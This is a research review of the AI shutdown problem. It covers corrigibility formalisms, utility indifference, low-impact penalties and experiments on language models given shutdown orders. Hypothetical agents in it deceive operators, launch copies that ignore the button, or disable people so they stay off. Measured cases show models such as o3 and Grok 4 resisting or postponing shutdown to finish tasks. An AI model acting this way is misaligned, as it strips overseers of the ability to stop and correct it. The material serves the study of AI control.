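# Specifying what it means for an AI to shut down safely

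## The shutdown problem and the goal it leaves undefined

The shutdown problem is the task of designing a useful AI agent that shuts down when asked and tries neither to prevent the request nor to cause it. Ordinary software does not pose this problem, because the operator can end the process or cut the power. The problem arises with agents capable enough to anticipate a shutdown and interfere with it. Most of the literature is about how to make such an agent accept the request, rather than what the agent should do once it has accepted. The instruction "shut down" is nearly complete for a machine that controls only its own processor, but it leaves much undefined when an agent has set other machines to work.

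The standard formulation of the shutdown problem comes from *Corrigibility* (2015), a workshop paper by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, written mostly at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Corrigibility* calls an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, and switching an agent off is the crudest form of correction. The agent in the paper is an expected utility maximiser. Its utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and it takes the action whose outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Under almost any utility function, such an agent has a reason to stay on, because it can do nothing more to increase utility once it is off.

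### The three-step model

In the model the agent first takes an action, a1. The programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Last, the agent takes a second action, a2. The programmers have two utility functions to work with. The normal utility function, U_N, scores outcomes while nobody has pressed the button. It is a first attempt at writing down the programmers' goals, and they do not trust it, which is why they want a button. The shutdown utility function, U_S, scores outcomes once somebody has pressed it. The task is to combine the two into one function, U, that meets five requirements:

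1. U must give the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U must give it no reason to prevent the press.
3. U must give it no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. U must favour building subagents (other programs or machines that can act without the agent) and successors only so far as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. In all other respects the agent should maximise U_N.

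None of the combinations that Soares and colleagues tried meets all five.

The shutdown problem combines two tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, distinguished them the following year in *Shutdown problem*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. The first task is to describe a utility function whose best attainable outcome is a safe suspension to disk. The second is to combine it with the agent's regular utility function so that the button determines which one the agent pursues, without giving the agent any incentive to control the button. Another Arbital article, *Utility indifference*, calls the second task "the switch problem" and states that it assumes a satisfactory U_S.

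The 2015 paper is about the switch. To get started on it, Soares and colleagues suppose that the programmers have already defined a predicate, Sh, which is true of every final action that counts as shutting down and false of the rest. After a button press, U_S then takes one of two values:

U_S = c_high if Sh(a2) is true, and c_low otherwise, where c_high > c_low.

With the switch, the agent's incentive to influence whether the button is pressed depends on the size of c_high. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent can earn 10 under U_N if nobody presses the button, and that the chance of a press is one half. It can deceive the programmers, which lowers the chance to 0.1, or provoke them, which raises it to 0.9, but either act reduces what it can earn under U_N to 9. If c_high is 0, leaving the programmers alone is worth 5 and deceiving them is worth 8.1. If c_high is 20, leaving them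 alone is worth 15 and provoking them is worth 18.9. If c_high is 10, the most the agent could have earned with the button unpressed, it does best by leaving them alone, which is worth 10, compared with 9.1 for deceiving them and 9.9 for provoking them. The paper recommends setting c_high to this maximum in the toy case.

This tuning does not change what shutdown means. Every pair of constants with c_high above c_low ranks the final actions in the same order, so if the programmers have defined Sh badly, the agent will shut down badly whichever constants they choose.

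The toy U_S also fails once the agent can build subagents. Suppose the agent uses its first action to launch a copy of itself that ignores the button, and its second to power down its own hardware. Sh depends only on the second action, so the agent receives all of c_high while the copy keeps running. For this reason, Soares and colleagues let U_S depend on a1 as well. U_S could then be almost any function, so they have to assume that it gives a low score to any action that leaves the agent unable to shut down fully. They don't settle what "fully" covers. In a footnote, they call the assumption of a ready-made U_S "unrealistic" and the definition of safe shutdown "a difficult problem in its own right". Near the end of the paper, they illustrate the difficulty with an agent that has a building half finished when the signal comes.

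Later work has mostly kept this arrangement. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems about the conditions under which agents will try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) presents a formal model of a machine assisting a human, in which shutdown is a variable with the value 1 or 0. Experimenters have made the same simplification. As Thorstad (2026) recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues warned thirteen language models, partway through a list of maths problems, that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. They counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer further questions anyway. In that test, shutting down means letting a script run, and nothing outside the test has to stop. It is sensible to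 study whether an AI will allow shutdown without defining what shutting down safely involves, provided that somebody works on the definition.

### Yudkowsky's conditions on U_S

Arbital's *Shutdown utility function* addresses that other half separately. Yudkowsky asks for a utility function that would make an agent shut down harmlessly, and warns that the problem probably looks trivial but is not. In his example of failure, an agent builds a subagent to take over all the matter in the universe and use it to prevent the original from being reactivated by accident.

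A rock is off and harmless, so he adds a condition to exclude it. The function must produce "just switch yourself off and do nothing else" in a generally intelligent agent, one that would make paperclips if it had a paperclip goal instead. This is in effect a controlled comparison, which keeps the intelligence fixed and changes the goal to test whether the harmless behaviour comes from the goal or from the machine's inability to do anything else.

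He also asks that the function be "omni-safe", meaning that the agent must shut down safely even if it could bring about any other outcome with a single action. No real machine will have all these options, but the condition rules out any U_S that is safe only because the agent cannot yet reach the dangerous outcomes.

Yudkowsky also rejects giving every outcome the same score as a way to remove the machine's motive for dangerous behaviour. Every action would then tie for best, so the instruction to maximise would not select any of them. The machine would still do something, because its internal processes would keep running, and the resulting behaviour might well be coherent and harmful. U_S therefore has to rank harmless behaviour above the rest.

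### Why "be off" can call for drastic action

The argument behind the universe-consuming subagent is short and doesn't require the agent to be malicious. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) calls the general pattern "entrenchment", in which an agent with a modest goal keeps spending resources to become more and more certain that it has reached that goal. The argument applies to U_S as follows.

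1. The agent maximises expected utility, and after the button press its utility function is U_S.
2. U_S is high if the machine goes off and stays off, and nothing else affects it.
3. The agent is never certain that the machine will stay off. It always gives some probability to a restart, whether by an operator, a thief or a faulty relay.
4. Some action open to the agent would make a restart less likely.
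5. So the agent prefers that action to simply powering down, whatever the action does to the rest of the world.

Suppose U_S is 1 if the machine stays off for the next hundred years and 0 if it does not. In this invented example, the chance of staying off is 0.99 if the agent just powers down, since somebody may want to use the machine again. The chance rises to 0.9999 if the agent first disables everyone who might restart it and then powers down. These probabilities are also the plans' expected utilities, so the agent chooses the second plan. It makes the same choice if 1 and 0 are replaced with any constants c_high > c_low, because the second plan's expected utility is still higher by 0.0099 × (c_high − c_low).

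A penalty for disabling people would reverse the choice if it were above 0.0099 on the 0-to-1 scale. But the programmers would have had to think of that penalty, and then of every other way to prevent a restart, such as cutting the region's power supply. They need a penalty on disturbing the world in general, so Yudkowsky classifies the whole problem under low impact.

Thorstad questions similar assumptions in the argument that agents will resist shutdown. He notes that it is disputed whether artificial agents maximise goals at all. Even if they do, an agent may have many goals, including respect for human wishes and well-being, and a step that serves one goal need not serve the whole set. By the same reasoning, an agent that cared at all seriously about the operators would not disable them for a gain of 0.0099. But in the 2015 design, U_S alone determines the agent's behaviour after the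 button press, so any such care has to be written into U_S. The programmers would then have to specify the human values that they did not trust themselves to specify in U_N.

Another fix is to shorten the horizon, so that U_S depends only on whether the machine is off at the next time step. Powering down at once achieves this with a probability of, say, 0.999. Disabling the people takes weeks, and the machine has to run throughout, so that plan scores close to 0 and the agent powers down instead. A restart next month no longer counts against powering down, which suits operators, since they often switch a machine off to repair it and then switch it on again. Goldstein and Robinson similarly say that goals with a deadline may be particularly immune to entrenchment, though an agent that is unsure of the date could still hedge.

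The one-step version ignores everything after that step. If the agent launches a program as it powers down, and the program carries on with the old goal, U_S gives this the same score as a clean stop. The toy U_S of the 2015 paper has the same gap. A short horizon also doesn't exclude quick harm. If cutting the electricity to a whole city raised the chance of being off at the next step from 0.999 to 0.9999, the agent would cut it. The operators in the example are safe because disabling people is slow, and they lose that protection under Yudkowsky's test, where every outcome is available as a single action.

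### A hard-wired shutdown action

A comment below Yudkowsky's article on Arbital describes what most engineers would try first, which is to write a routine that switches the power off and let an instruction to shut down override whatever the agent's maximising code was about to do. This works for simple agents without giving them a goal for shutting down, and Soares and colleagues agree that it is straightforward to program. Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains why it fails for agents that can rewrite their own code. An agent still searching for ways to make paperclips will work out that the routine reduces the number it can make and will remove it, possibly while concealing the removal. To prevent that, the designers must give the agent a goal under which it wants to keep the routine, and for the case where the button is pressed that goal is again U_S.

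The same comment proposes a goal based on the routine, in which the agent aims for a probability above 99.999% that the routine runs. Once the agent passes that threshold, it gains nothing from further certainty. Below the threshold, though, it still has every reason to raise the probability, and above it, the agent is indifferent between violent and harmless plans, which is the constant function's defect on a smaller scale. The commenter also points out that an uncooperative AI might get around the goal by copying itself. The routine cuts the power to one computer, which is a good definition of shutdown only for an AI that exists on one computer.

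### Giving an AI the goal of being off

The philosophers Goldstein and Robinson are much more hopeful about defining shutdown. They propose building AIs whose only final goal is their own shutdown. Such an AI would press its off-button immediately if it could, so its designers put the button out of reach, for example in a locked safe, and offer access in exchange for completed tasks. If the AI learns to crack the safe, it uses this dangerous skill to turn itself off.

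Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to define than alternative goals such as human flourishing, which nobody knows how to articulate for a machine. Shutdown could mean that the AI's use of computing power falls below a threshold, and a trainer could reward the AI each time it presses a button that turns it off. The same definition would work for every task. They grant that an AI trained in this way may come to value the act of pressing the button, and may disable the button's mechanism so that it can keep pressing. Shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing, but that doesn't make the threshold definition adequate. An agent can bring its own computing below any threshold by moving the work to a subagent on someone else's machines, or by wrecking the power station. Goldstein and Robinson expect a shutdown-seeking AI to build shutdown-seeking subagents, because it would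 face the same risks from an unsafe subagent as people face from an unsafe AI. That holds only if the subagent threatens the parent's sole goal, which is to be shut down.

They see an asymmetry in entrenchment, because an agent that has made its thousand paperclips can keep checking them, whereas an agent that has shut down can do nothing further. An agent trying to shut down also cannot wrongly believe that it has succeeded, since anything that is thinking has not shut down. Both observations are correct, but they concern the moment of shutdown. The agent in the numerical example does its damage before then, and it is uncertain about the next hundred years.

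Goldstein and Robinson consider an agent that might disempower humanity first, out of fear that its attempt to shut down could fail and that people would then stop it from trying again. They answer that the attack is itself risky, because people may fight back and block the agent's goal, so simply trying to shut down is more reliable. How much this risk deters the agent depends on what happens after a failed attack. In the example, if people respond by keeping the machine running, the attack is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 0.9901. But Goldstein and Robinson add that people who notice such an attack can always let the AI shut down at once. If they do, and the machine then has the same 0.99 chance of staying off as before, a failed attack leaves the agent no worse off, and any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile.

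They also distinguish temporary from permanent shutdown. An AI that seeks a temporary shutdown might first set up cyber defences so that nobody can permanently disable it while it is off. They think an AI that seeks permanent shutdown may have less reason to entrench itself. This is true of defences against being disabled, but a restart would defeat the goal of permanent shutdown, so the AI has reason to prevent one. The same motive appears in their own most alarming case, where an AI that regards all its copies as itself might try to destroy the whole world to make sure that every copy stays off.

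Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, examines the same idea but is warier about how the goal is worded. In the proposal he examines, the AI's primary goal is to be shut down, and useful work is its second-best option. The AI sits in a deliberately weak enclosure inside a strong one, with the off-button between them, so that an AI with worrying abilities could reach the button before it reached the outside world. He lists several ways this could still go wrong. The AI might blow up the world in order to be off. It might first release other powerful AI systems to make sure that its shutdown has succeeded, or delay while it rearranges the world in favour of its plan. Under some theories of rational choice, it might even delay to help similar AIs shut down, reasoning that if it helps them, they probably help it too.

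Naming the button in the goal helps only partly. If the goal is to press the button, the AI may find a way to press it and keep running, perhaps pressing it repeatedly to be sure. If the goal is to be off, any way of turning off satisfies it. Conitzer suggests combining the two, so that the goal is to shut down by pressing the button. This excludes blowing up the world as the means of shutdown, but it doesn't restrict what the AI does beforehand to make the shutdown last.

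Conitzer treats restarts mainly as a temptation for the operators. After an expensive system turns itself off, they may switch it back on with a stronger inner enclosure, but the safeguard is pointless if they don't first study what happened. An AI that wanted to stay off and could foresee a restart would have a motive to deal with the operators before shutting down. Conitzer therefore proposes asking for a shutdown that is quick and graceful and has little influence on the world. He admits that this is hard to specify precisely, and writes that a better account of what it means to affect the world as little as possible would let designers tell the AI to press the button and do nothing else.

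## What has to stop, and what may be left unfinished

Conitzer asks for a shutdown that is both quick and graceful, but an agent in the middle of physical work may not be able to manage both. Soares and colleagues suggest that an agent that runs on a single computer and has barely affected the outside world could shut down easily, by suspending itself to disk and turning off the power. Shutdown is harder for an agent that has begun to construct a building. If it drops control of its heavy machinery as soon as the signal arrives, it may endanger people nearby. If it takes down everything it has started, parts of the agent must stay active for hours or days. Soares and colleagues also think that any policy of having the agent dispose of dangerous materials is vulnerable to what Nick Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, where an agent satisfies the letter of its goal in a way nobody intended.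 For instance, an agent that must leave no hazard behind might keep digging because it can never be sure that the soil under the site is safe.

### Halting and aborting

An AI that halts stops acting at once and leaves everything as it is. An AI that aborts winds down its unfinished plans before stopping, so that little harm or change remains. On the building site, a halt may leave a steel beam hanging from a crane, whereas in an abort the crane lowers the beam first.

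Operators often press the shutdown button because they suspect that something is wrong with the agent, but an abort puts that same agent in charge of undoing its work. An agent on a construction site can lower one beam in a minute, and anyone there can see whether it is doing so. Having it dismantle the building would leave a possibly faulty agent in control of the cranes for weeks.

The agent can leave itself less to do at shutdown by preparing in advance. In *Abortable plans*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines an AI that is told to paint a car pink and starts by building nanomachines that copy themselves. With an ordinary shutdown button, the AI suspends itself, but the machines it has made may carry on. With an abort button, it would have designed the machines from the start so that a single instruction makes them and all their copies quietly self-destruct. His criterion is that the abort, together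 with whatever the AI did before it, should have minimum impact on the world. The AI then has very little to do after the button press, although the operators still depend on a self-destruct mechanism that it designed.

The criterion doesn't settle what happens to the car. If the machines have painted one door when the order comes and then self-destruct, that door stays pink. Stripping the paint would restore the car but require more action. Which option has less impact depends on the measure of impact, and Yudkowsky's short article doesn't give one.

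Some tasks may have no abortable plan. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, gives the example of a surgeon, who should decline a worrying operation rather than stop partway through. Claude should likewise raise concerns before starting a task, because an incomplete action can do more harm than finishing or never starting. The passage covers Claude's own doubts about a task, not an operator's order to stop. After such an order, a designer could let an agent continue to the next safe stopping point, as a surgeon would close the wound. But if the agent chooses those points, it can place them arbitrarily far apart.

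### Three meanings of "off"

Even a plain halt requires specifying what has to stop. Under the least demanding definition, an agent is off when its own process has ended. Operators can easily check this on a machine they control, but software that the agent wrote last week may still be moving loads by crane.

A stricter meaning requires all subagents to have ended too. Somebody then has to decide what counts as a subagent. The crane software surely does, but it is less clear whether to count a scheduling script that the agent wrote for the site office and the staff now use every day. Stopping everything at once can also cause the accident the operators wanted to avoid.

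Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, let the designer choose among such meanings. They model shutdown as a set of "safe states" that the agent cannot leave once it enters. The designer may count as safe only states in which the agent has shut down without creating remote subagents, or only those in which it has shut down harmlessly. They concede that it may be difficult in practice to quantify whether an agent has created subagents. Their theorems are about whether an agent that reaches the safe states in one setting will also reach them in a slightly different one. The guarantee can fail for an agent that "plays dead" by moving to a state that closely resembles a safe one but that it can leave. An operator who checks only whether the machine is silent could not distinguish that state from a safe one.

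*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives the most demanding meaning, in which the agent should ideally cease its influence on the world and responsibly return control to the user. Its example is a system in charge of an electricity network, which may be dangerous to switch off directly. It is more reasonable to read "cease its influence" as meaning that the agent no longer steers anything, since it cannot end all its influence while the walls it has built are still standing. Returning control also requires a person who can take it. The site manager needs the drawings and must know how to operate the cranes, so whether the agent is off in this sense depends partly on what people can do.

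European law also covers the state in which an AI system stops. The consolidated text of the EU AI Act on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The article does not define a safe state.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

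Carey and Everitt built a formal model of the shutdown problem that includes subagents and the harm that a shutdown can do. The variable H is the human's instruction, and H = 0 is a request to shut down. The variable S records the result, and S = 0 means that the AI system and any subagents have shut down. S is separate from the agent's decision to obey, because an agent that has built an uncontrollable subagent may decide to shut down and fail. U is the human's utility, with 0 as a neutral level. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

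- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The notation do(H = 0) means that the request arrives from outside the model, whatever the circumstances, and the agent and its subagents must then shut down with certainty.
- **Vigilance:** The human requests shutdown whenever, on the information available to them, they can expect a better result from shutdown than from letting the agent proceed. The agent must act so that this holds.
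- **Caution:** E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Here U_{S=0} is the utility the human would get if the agent shut down, whether or not anyone actually asks it to.

Vigilance, obedience and caution together guarantee that the human can expect at least the neutral level, 0. When shutdown is better than continuing, a vigilant human requests it and an obedient agent complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good. The human can therefore expect at least as much as shutdown would give, and caution ensures that the expected value of shutdown is not below 0.

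Without caution, an agent can obey every order and still leave its operators unable to shut it down without making things worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a controller runs a region's power grid and that 0 is how well off people were before it arrived. Over several years it rearranges the network so that only it can balance supply and demand, and the engineers forget the manual procedures. Then it develops a fault that will put the region at −20 over the coming year. Switching it off would black out the region and put it at −100, so the operators rightly leave it on. The controller is obedient, because it would switch off if they asked, and the operators are vigilant. But E[U_{S=0}] is −100, so the controller fails the test of caution. If it had kept the manual procedures working, so that shutdown would return the region to 0, the operators would have switched it off as soon as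 they noticed the fault.

Caution still permits some bad endings. U includes the good that the agent did before it stopped, so a controller that had already produced benefits worth 150 could cause a blackout scored at −100 and still pass with a total of +50. Caution also averages U over circumstances. If a shutdown would leave the region at +2 on 99 days out of 100 and at −100 on the remaining day, the expectation is 0.98 and the controller passes. Carey and Everitt assume that U already incorporates any aversion to risk, so whoever writes down U has to score blackouts well below −100 if people dread them.

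Carey and Everitt acknowledge this dependence. Their definitions of vigilance and caution both contain the human's true utility function, and designers who had that function could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less use for instructions. They suggest that penalties on large or irreversible effects, such as attainable utility preservation, could promote caution without the true utility function. Obedience doesn't depend on human values, but the agent has to understand what shutdown is. They say the question of what shutdown is has had only limited attention since the 2015 paper raised it, and they cite one later paper on it.

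### Preparing for the order

The controller cannot retrain a region's engineers in the minute after the shutdown order arrives, so it has to prepare for a safe shutdown during its ordinary work. But its goal during that work is U_N, which may give it no incentive to prepare.

Soares and colleagues found that a well-known way of making an agent neutral about the button does not supply that reason. The technique, utility indifference, compensates the agent if someone presses the button, so that it expects the same utility whether or not this happens. For a first action a1, the compensation is

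f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1],

and after a press the agent receives U_S + f(a1).

In their illustration, an agent starts a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. Suppose, with invented figures, that it can write a quick version that ignores the shutdown signal or a slower one that brings the machines safely to a halt. The quick version is worth 100 under U_N if nobody presses the button and −1,000 under U_S if somebody does. The slower version is worth 99 and 0. With the quick version, the compensation is 1,100, so a press is worth −1,000 + 1,100 = 100 to the agent. With the slower version, a press is worth 0 + 99 = 99. The agent therefore writes the quick version, however likely a press is. Theorem 6 in the 2015 paper shows that in general the agent prefers the action that does better under U_N, no matter how small the advantage or how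 large the loss under U_S. Even a perfect definition of safe shutdown would not be enough, because the compensation cancels any loss under U_S.

Designers also can't require the agent to put staying stoppable above everything else. Soares and colleagues point out that it would then use valuable resources to verify repeatedly that it could still shut down. There must be some right amount of resources to devote to staying stoppable, but they leave open what it is.

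Causal indifference is a variant that makes the agent pay for preparation. As Carey and Everitt present it, the agent chooses the policy that maximises

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)].

The agent plans for both cases but treats the press as something it cannot influence, and it gets no compensation. The quick crane software now scores 100 − 1,000 = −900 and the slower version scores 99 + 0 = 99, so the agent writes the slower one. This choice depends on the scale of U_S. If ignoring the signal lost only 0.5 under U_S, the quick version would score 99.5 and the agent would write that one. The gap between c_high and c_low in the toy U_S therefore determines how much the agent gives up to prepare for a press, although that gap made no difference to how it behaves after one.

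Causal indifference does not by itself make an agent cautious. Carey and Everitt prove that a causally indifferent agent can be shutdown instructable, but their proof assumes that, for large enough penalties, the agent's best policy is cautious and keeps the human vigilant. The utility function U_S in the proof penalises the agent only for failing to shut down, so it would not make a crane lower its load before stopping.

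The variant also gives the agent strange beliefs about how the button press relates to what people intend and do, as Taylor (2016) points out in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*. Suppose the operators would press the button only if fire broke out on the site. The agent plans for a press without a fire, so it may prepare a shutdown that depends on the site's power supply.

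### How current models respond to an order to stop

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested whether language models stop when told to. When a model asked for the next maths problem, it triggered a shutdown script. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time when told that the instruction took priority over all others.

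Thorstad doesn't find the high rates surprising, since the models had orders to complete a task and no reason to think that a shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He also cites a reply by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. They told three models that they could shut themselves down by continuing to ask for the next task, and the resistance disappeared, even when they also told the models that a more capable system would replace them. This suggests that at least some of the apparent resistance was uncertainty about which order took priority or what complying involved. Schlatter and colleagues also tried clearer instructions, but concluded that resistance can be hard to eliminate in some systems.

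A larger experiment, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026), gave models a way to check who was asking them to shut down. It inserted a shutdown request into recordings of AI agents at work and asked a model what it would do next. The recordings covered 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers working with coding agents). Testing seven models with six wordings of the request at ten positions in each recording gave 63,000 tests. A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask the test software to verify the operator's signature.

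Models failed to comply in 0.8% of the tests built on software repairs, 3.6% of those built on command-line tasks and 1.4% of those built on developers' sessions. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% everywhere. A separate AI model classified the reasons given in the non-compliant responses. The commonest were:

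| Stated reason, as a share of non-compliant responses | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The task is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| The model agrees to stop but selects "postpone" | 1.8% | 0.0% | 18.5% |
| No reason stated | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |

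The models' explanations may not be the real causes of their behaviour, but other results also suggest that unfinished work plays a part. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a request and then postponed the shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the test software had confirmed the signature, so doubt about the sender can't explain all of them. Non-compliance was lowest in all three collections when a notice said that the task had been cancelled and the changes would not be used. This wording removes the reason to finish, though it doesn't explicitly order the model to stop.

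The signature check matters for safe stopping as well as for obedience, because a forged order to stop is itself dangerous when an agent has a beam in the air. In earlier runs without the check, Qwen's non-compliance rate on Terminal-Bench 2 was 47.5% and Fable 5's was 23.0%. Biyani and colleagues also hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read while working, where the right response was to carry on. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 such cases, Fable 5 in one, and Qwen in none.

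The main experiment's scoring rules treat shutdown as a halt. A model that proposes another task command or tool call counts as non-compliant, so one that tried to restore a half-edited file before stopping could get the same result as one that ignored the order. That is reasonable when the worst consequence is an unsubmitted repair, but it would be a poor rule for the building site. The test software also blocked any commands the models proposed, and a reply of "terminate" did not show that a process had ended for good. Neither this experiment nor that of Schlatter and colleagues measured the state of the world after stopping, so a model that agreed to terminate with a database half moved to a new server would score as fully compliant.

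## Armstrong's reduced impact as a definition of safe shutdown

Judging a shutdown by the state of the world it leaves behind requires a way to score how much the agent has changed the world. Researchers have tried to develop such a score for low-impact AI, usually for an agent that carries out a task while disturbing as little else as possible. In Arbital's *Low impact*, Yudkowsky suggests that an agent that disturbs fewer things of every kind might be safe even without a complete list of harms to avoid. People may also agree on how large a change is when they disagree about whether it is good. For example, Naiff and Goel (2023) remark in *Low-impact agency* that Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful.

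Yudkowsky treats U_S as the special case in which no task is left. If the agent has nothing to achieve after the button press, its designers can delete the task from its goal and keep only the penalty for changing the world. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote in *Reduced impact AI* (2013) that his own penalty, taken alone, was "a complicated way of making the AI do absolutely nothing". He added a goal to make the AI useful, whereas U_S is meant to make the agent do nothing.

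This looks easier than low impact for a working agent, whose designers must separate the effects they want from the ones they don't. In Yudkowsky's pink-car example, they want the owner to notice the new colour but don't want the nanomachines to keep replicating. An agent with no task has no wanted effects to protect, provided nothing needs doing at the end. Yudkowsky points out that an AI told to shut down a nuclear plant should err on the side of preventing a release of radioactivity, and he doubts that a generic measure of change can express this. An agent that was running the plant when its own button was pressed would face the same difficulty, because it would still have to cool the reactor. In the Arbital article on U_S, he therefore rates a utility function for aborting as harder than one for shutting down, and advises starting with shutdown.

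### Comparing the world with one that has no AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, worked the idea out in most detail. Their AI maximises

U = u − μR.

Here u is an ordinary utility function for the task, R is the penalty for impact, and μ sets how much the penalty counts. They want u to have an upper limit that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty, so that it can't justify a huge impact with a huge gain in u.

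R compares what happens if the AI runs with what happens if it never does. The AI starts only if a signal gets through a wire that crosses an unstable gas. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the very unlikely event that the gas blocks it and the AI never runs. P is a probability distribution over possible worlds, and the AI has low impact if P given X is close to P given ¬X. Armstrong and Levinstein also put the AI in a sealed room, because people who saw it running would behave differently whatever it did.

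The two worlds will never match atom for atom, so R has to ignore trivial differences. One proposal describes the world coarsely, by millions or billions of assorted variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V_w is the list of values these variables take in world w, then

R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|.

R is the largest change that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any one list of values for the variables. The variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, don't have to matter to anyone. The hope is that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of them.

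Taking the maximum is a poor choice for defining safe shutdown. Suppose a million lists are equally likely without the AI, and the AI moves the world to a different million that are also equally likely. None of the original outcomes is still possible, yet R is only one in a million. Adding up the differences instead would give 2, the highest possible total. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of the maximum, and a definition of shutdown would need one.

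They also consider measuring impact by how much it matters to know X, that the AI ran. For a large collection of utility functions u′ and sets of other facts F, R would be the largest value of |E(u′ | F, X) − E(u′ | F, ¬X)|. If the expected value of every u′ is nearly the same whether or not the AI ran, given any F, the AI had little impact.

A third measure is how easily an observer could tell that the AI had run. Let b be what is known before the AI starts, and g the full data about the world at a later time, perhaps 50 years on. P now stands for the judgement of an idealised reasoner with unlimited computing power, and E′ for the AI's own estimate of what that reasoner would conclude. The reasoner reads a random proportion ρ of the data, written g^ρ. Armstrong and Levinstein look for the smallest ρ at which

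E′[P(g^ρ | X, b) / P(g^ρ | ¬X, b)] > 10,

or at which the same ratio turned upside down exceeds 10. An AI that has taken over the planet leaves traces everywhere, so a small sample gives it away. The paper sets R equal to this ρ, which can't be right as it stands, because ρ is larger for an AI that leaves fewer traces and the goal subtracts R. Using 1 − ρ would repair the sign.

### The weight, and effects the designers want

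The designers could set μ by starting with a value so high that the AI does nothing and lowering it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein don't think this is especially safe, because a million small reductions might change nothing and the next might allow a dangerous plan. There may be no safe value, since people would report, discuss and imitate any visible success by the AI.

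Some recent work avoids a fixed weight. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight while the agent operates and gives formal guarantees on how often the agent violates its limits. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) separates safety terms from the task reward, ranks them above it, and proves that the higher terms dominate even when the agent only approximates them. If U_S is −μR, the choice of weight doesn't matter after a button press, because every positive μ ranks the available actions in the same order. Before the press it still matters, as the scale of U_S did for the causally indifferent agent.

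Armstrong and Levinstein let a wanted effect through by exempting the AI's output. Suppose the AI sends a message O. They arrange for a random process to produce a message if the AI never starts, so that O has some chance of appearing either way, and change the penalty to

R = max_w |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|.

The AI's world is now compared with one in which the same message, O, appeared by chance. The AI is penalized for any influence on the future except through the content of O, which is as dangerous as before. A narrower version exempts only an announced result from the penalty. If the AI picks one of a thousand stocks, the announcement might be that its choice beat all the others, which a random pick would do one time in a thousand.

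For shutdown, exempting an inspector's announcement that a building site is safe would only remove a penalty. It would not give the agent a reason to make the site safe, which in the original design comes from u. An agent that has to lower a beam before it stops therefore still needs a task and a weight to go with it.

### The half-finished building

Naiff and Goel divide low impact into three problems: choosing a baseline, choosing a measure of the difference from it, and predicting both with an imperfect model of the world. The baseline is the first of these to cause difficulty on the building site.

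Suppose U_S is −R, where R uses Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison with a world in which the AI was never switched on. The operators press the button after the agent has spent a year on a building under U_N. In the baseline world, the plot is a field. If the agent powers down, it leaves a steel frame there. Dismantling the frame, filling in the foundations and sowing the field would lower R, so the agent keeps working under U_S, the goal meant to stop it. It then has reason to erase the site records and the neighbours' memories of the building, since these also differ from the baseline. If a human contractor would have put up the same building without the AI, the baseline contains a finished building and the agent does best by completing it.

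Naiff and Goel warn that with this baseline the agent should reverse its past actions "with no consideration for the possible harm that reversal may cause". They say the problem arises when the agent has already done impactful things, either before it took impact into account or because some other incentive outweighed it. An agent that has kept R small throughout has little to undo, but one that switches to U_S at a button press may have years of work to reverse, and other people may have made plans that depend on that work.

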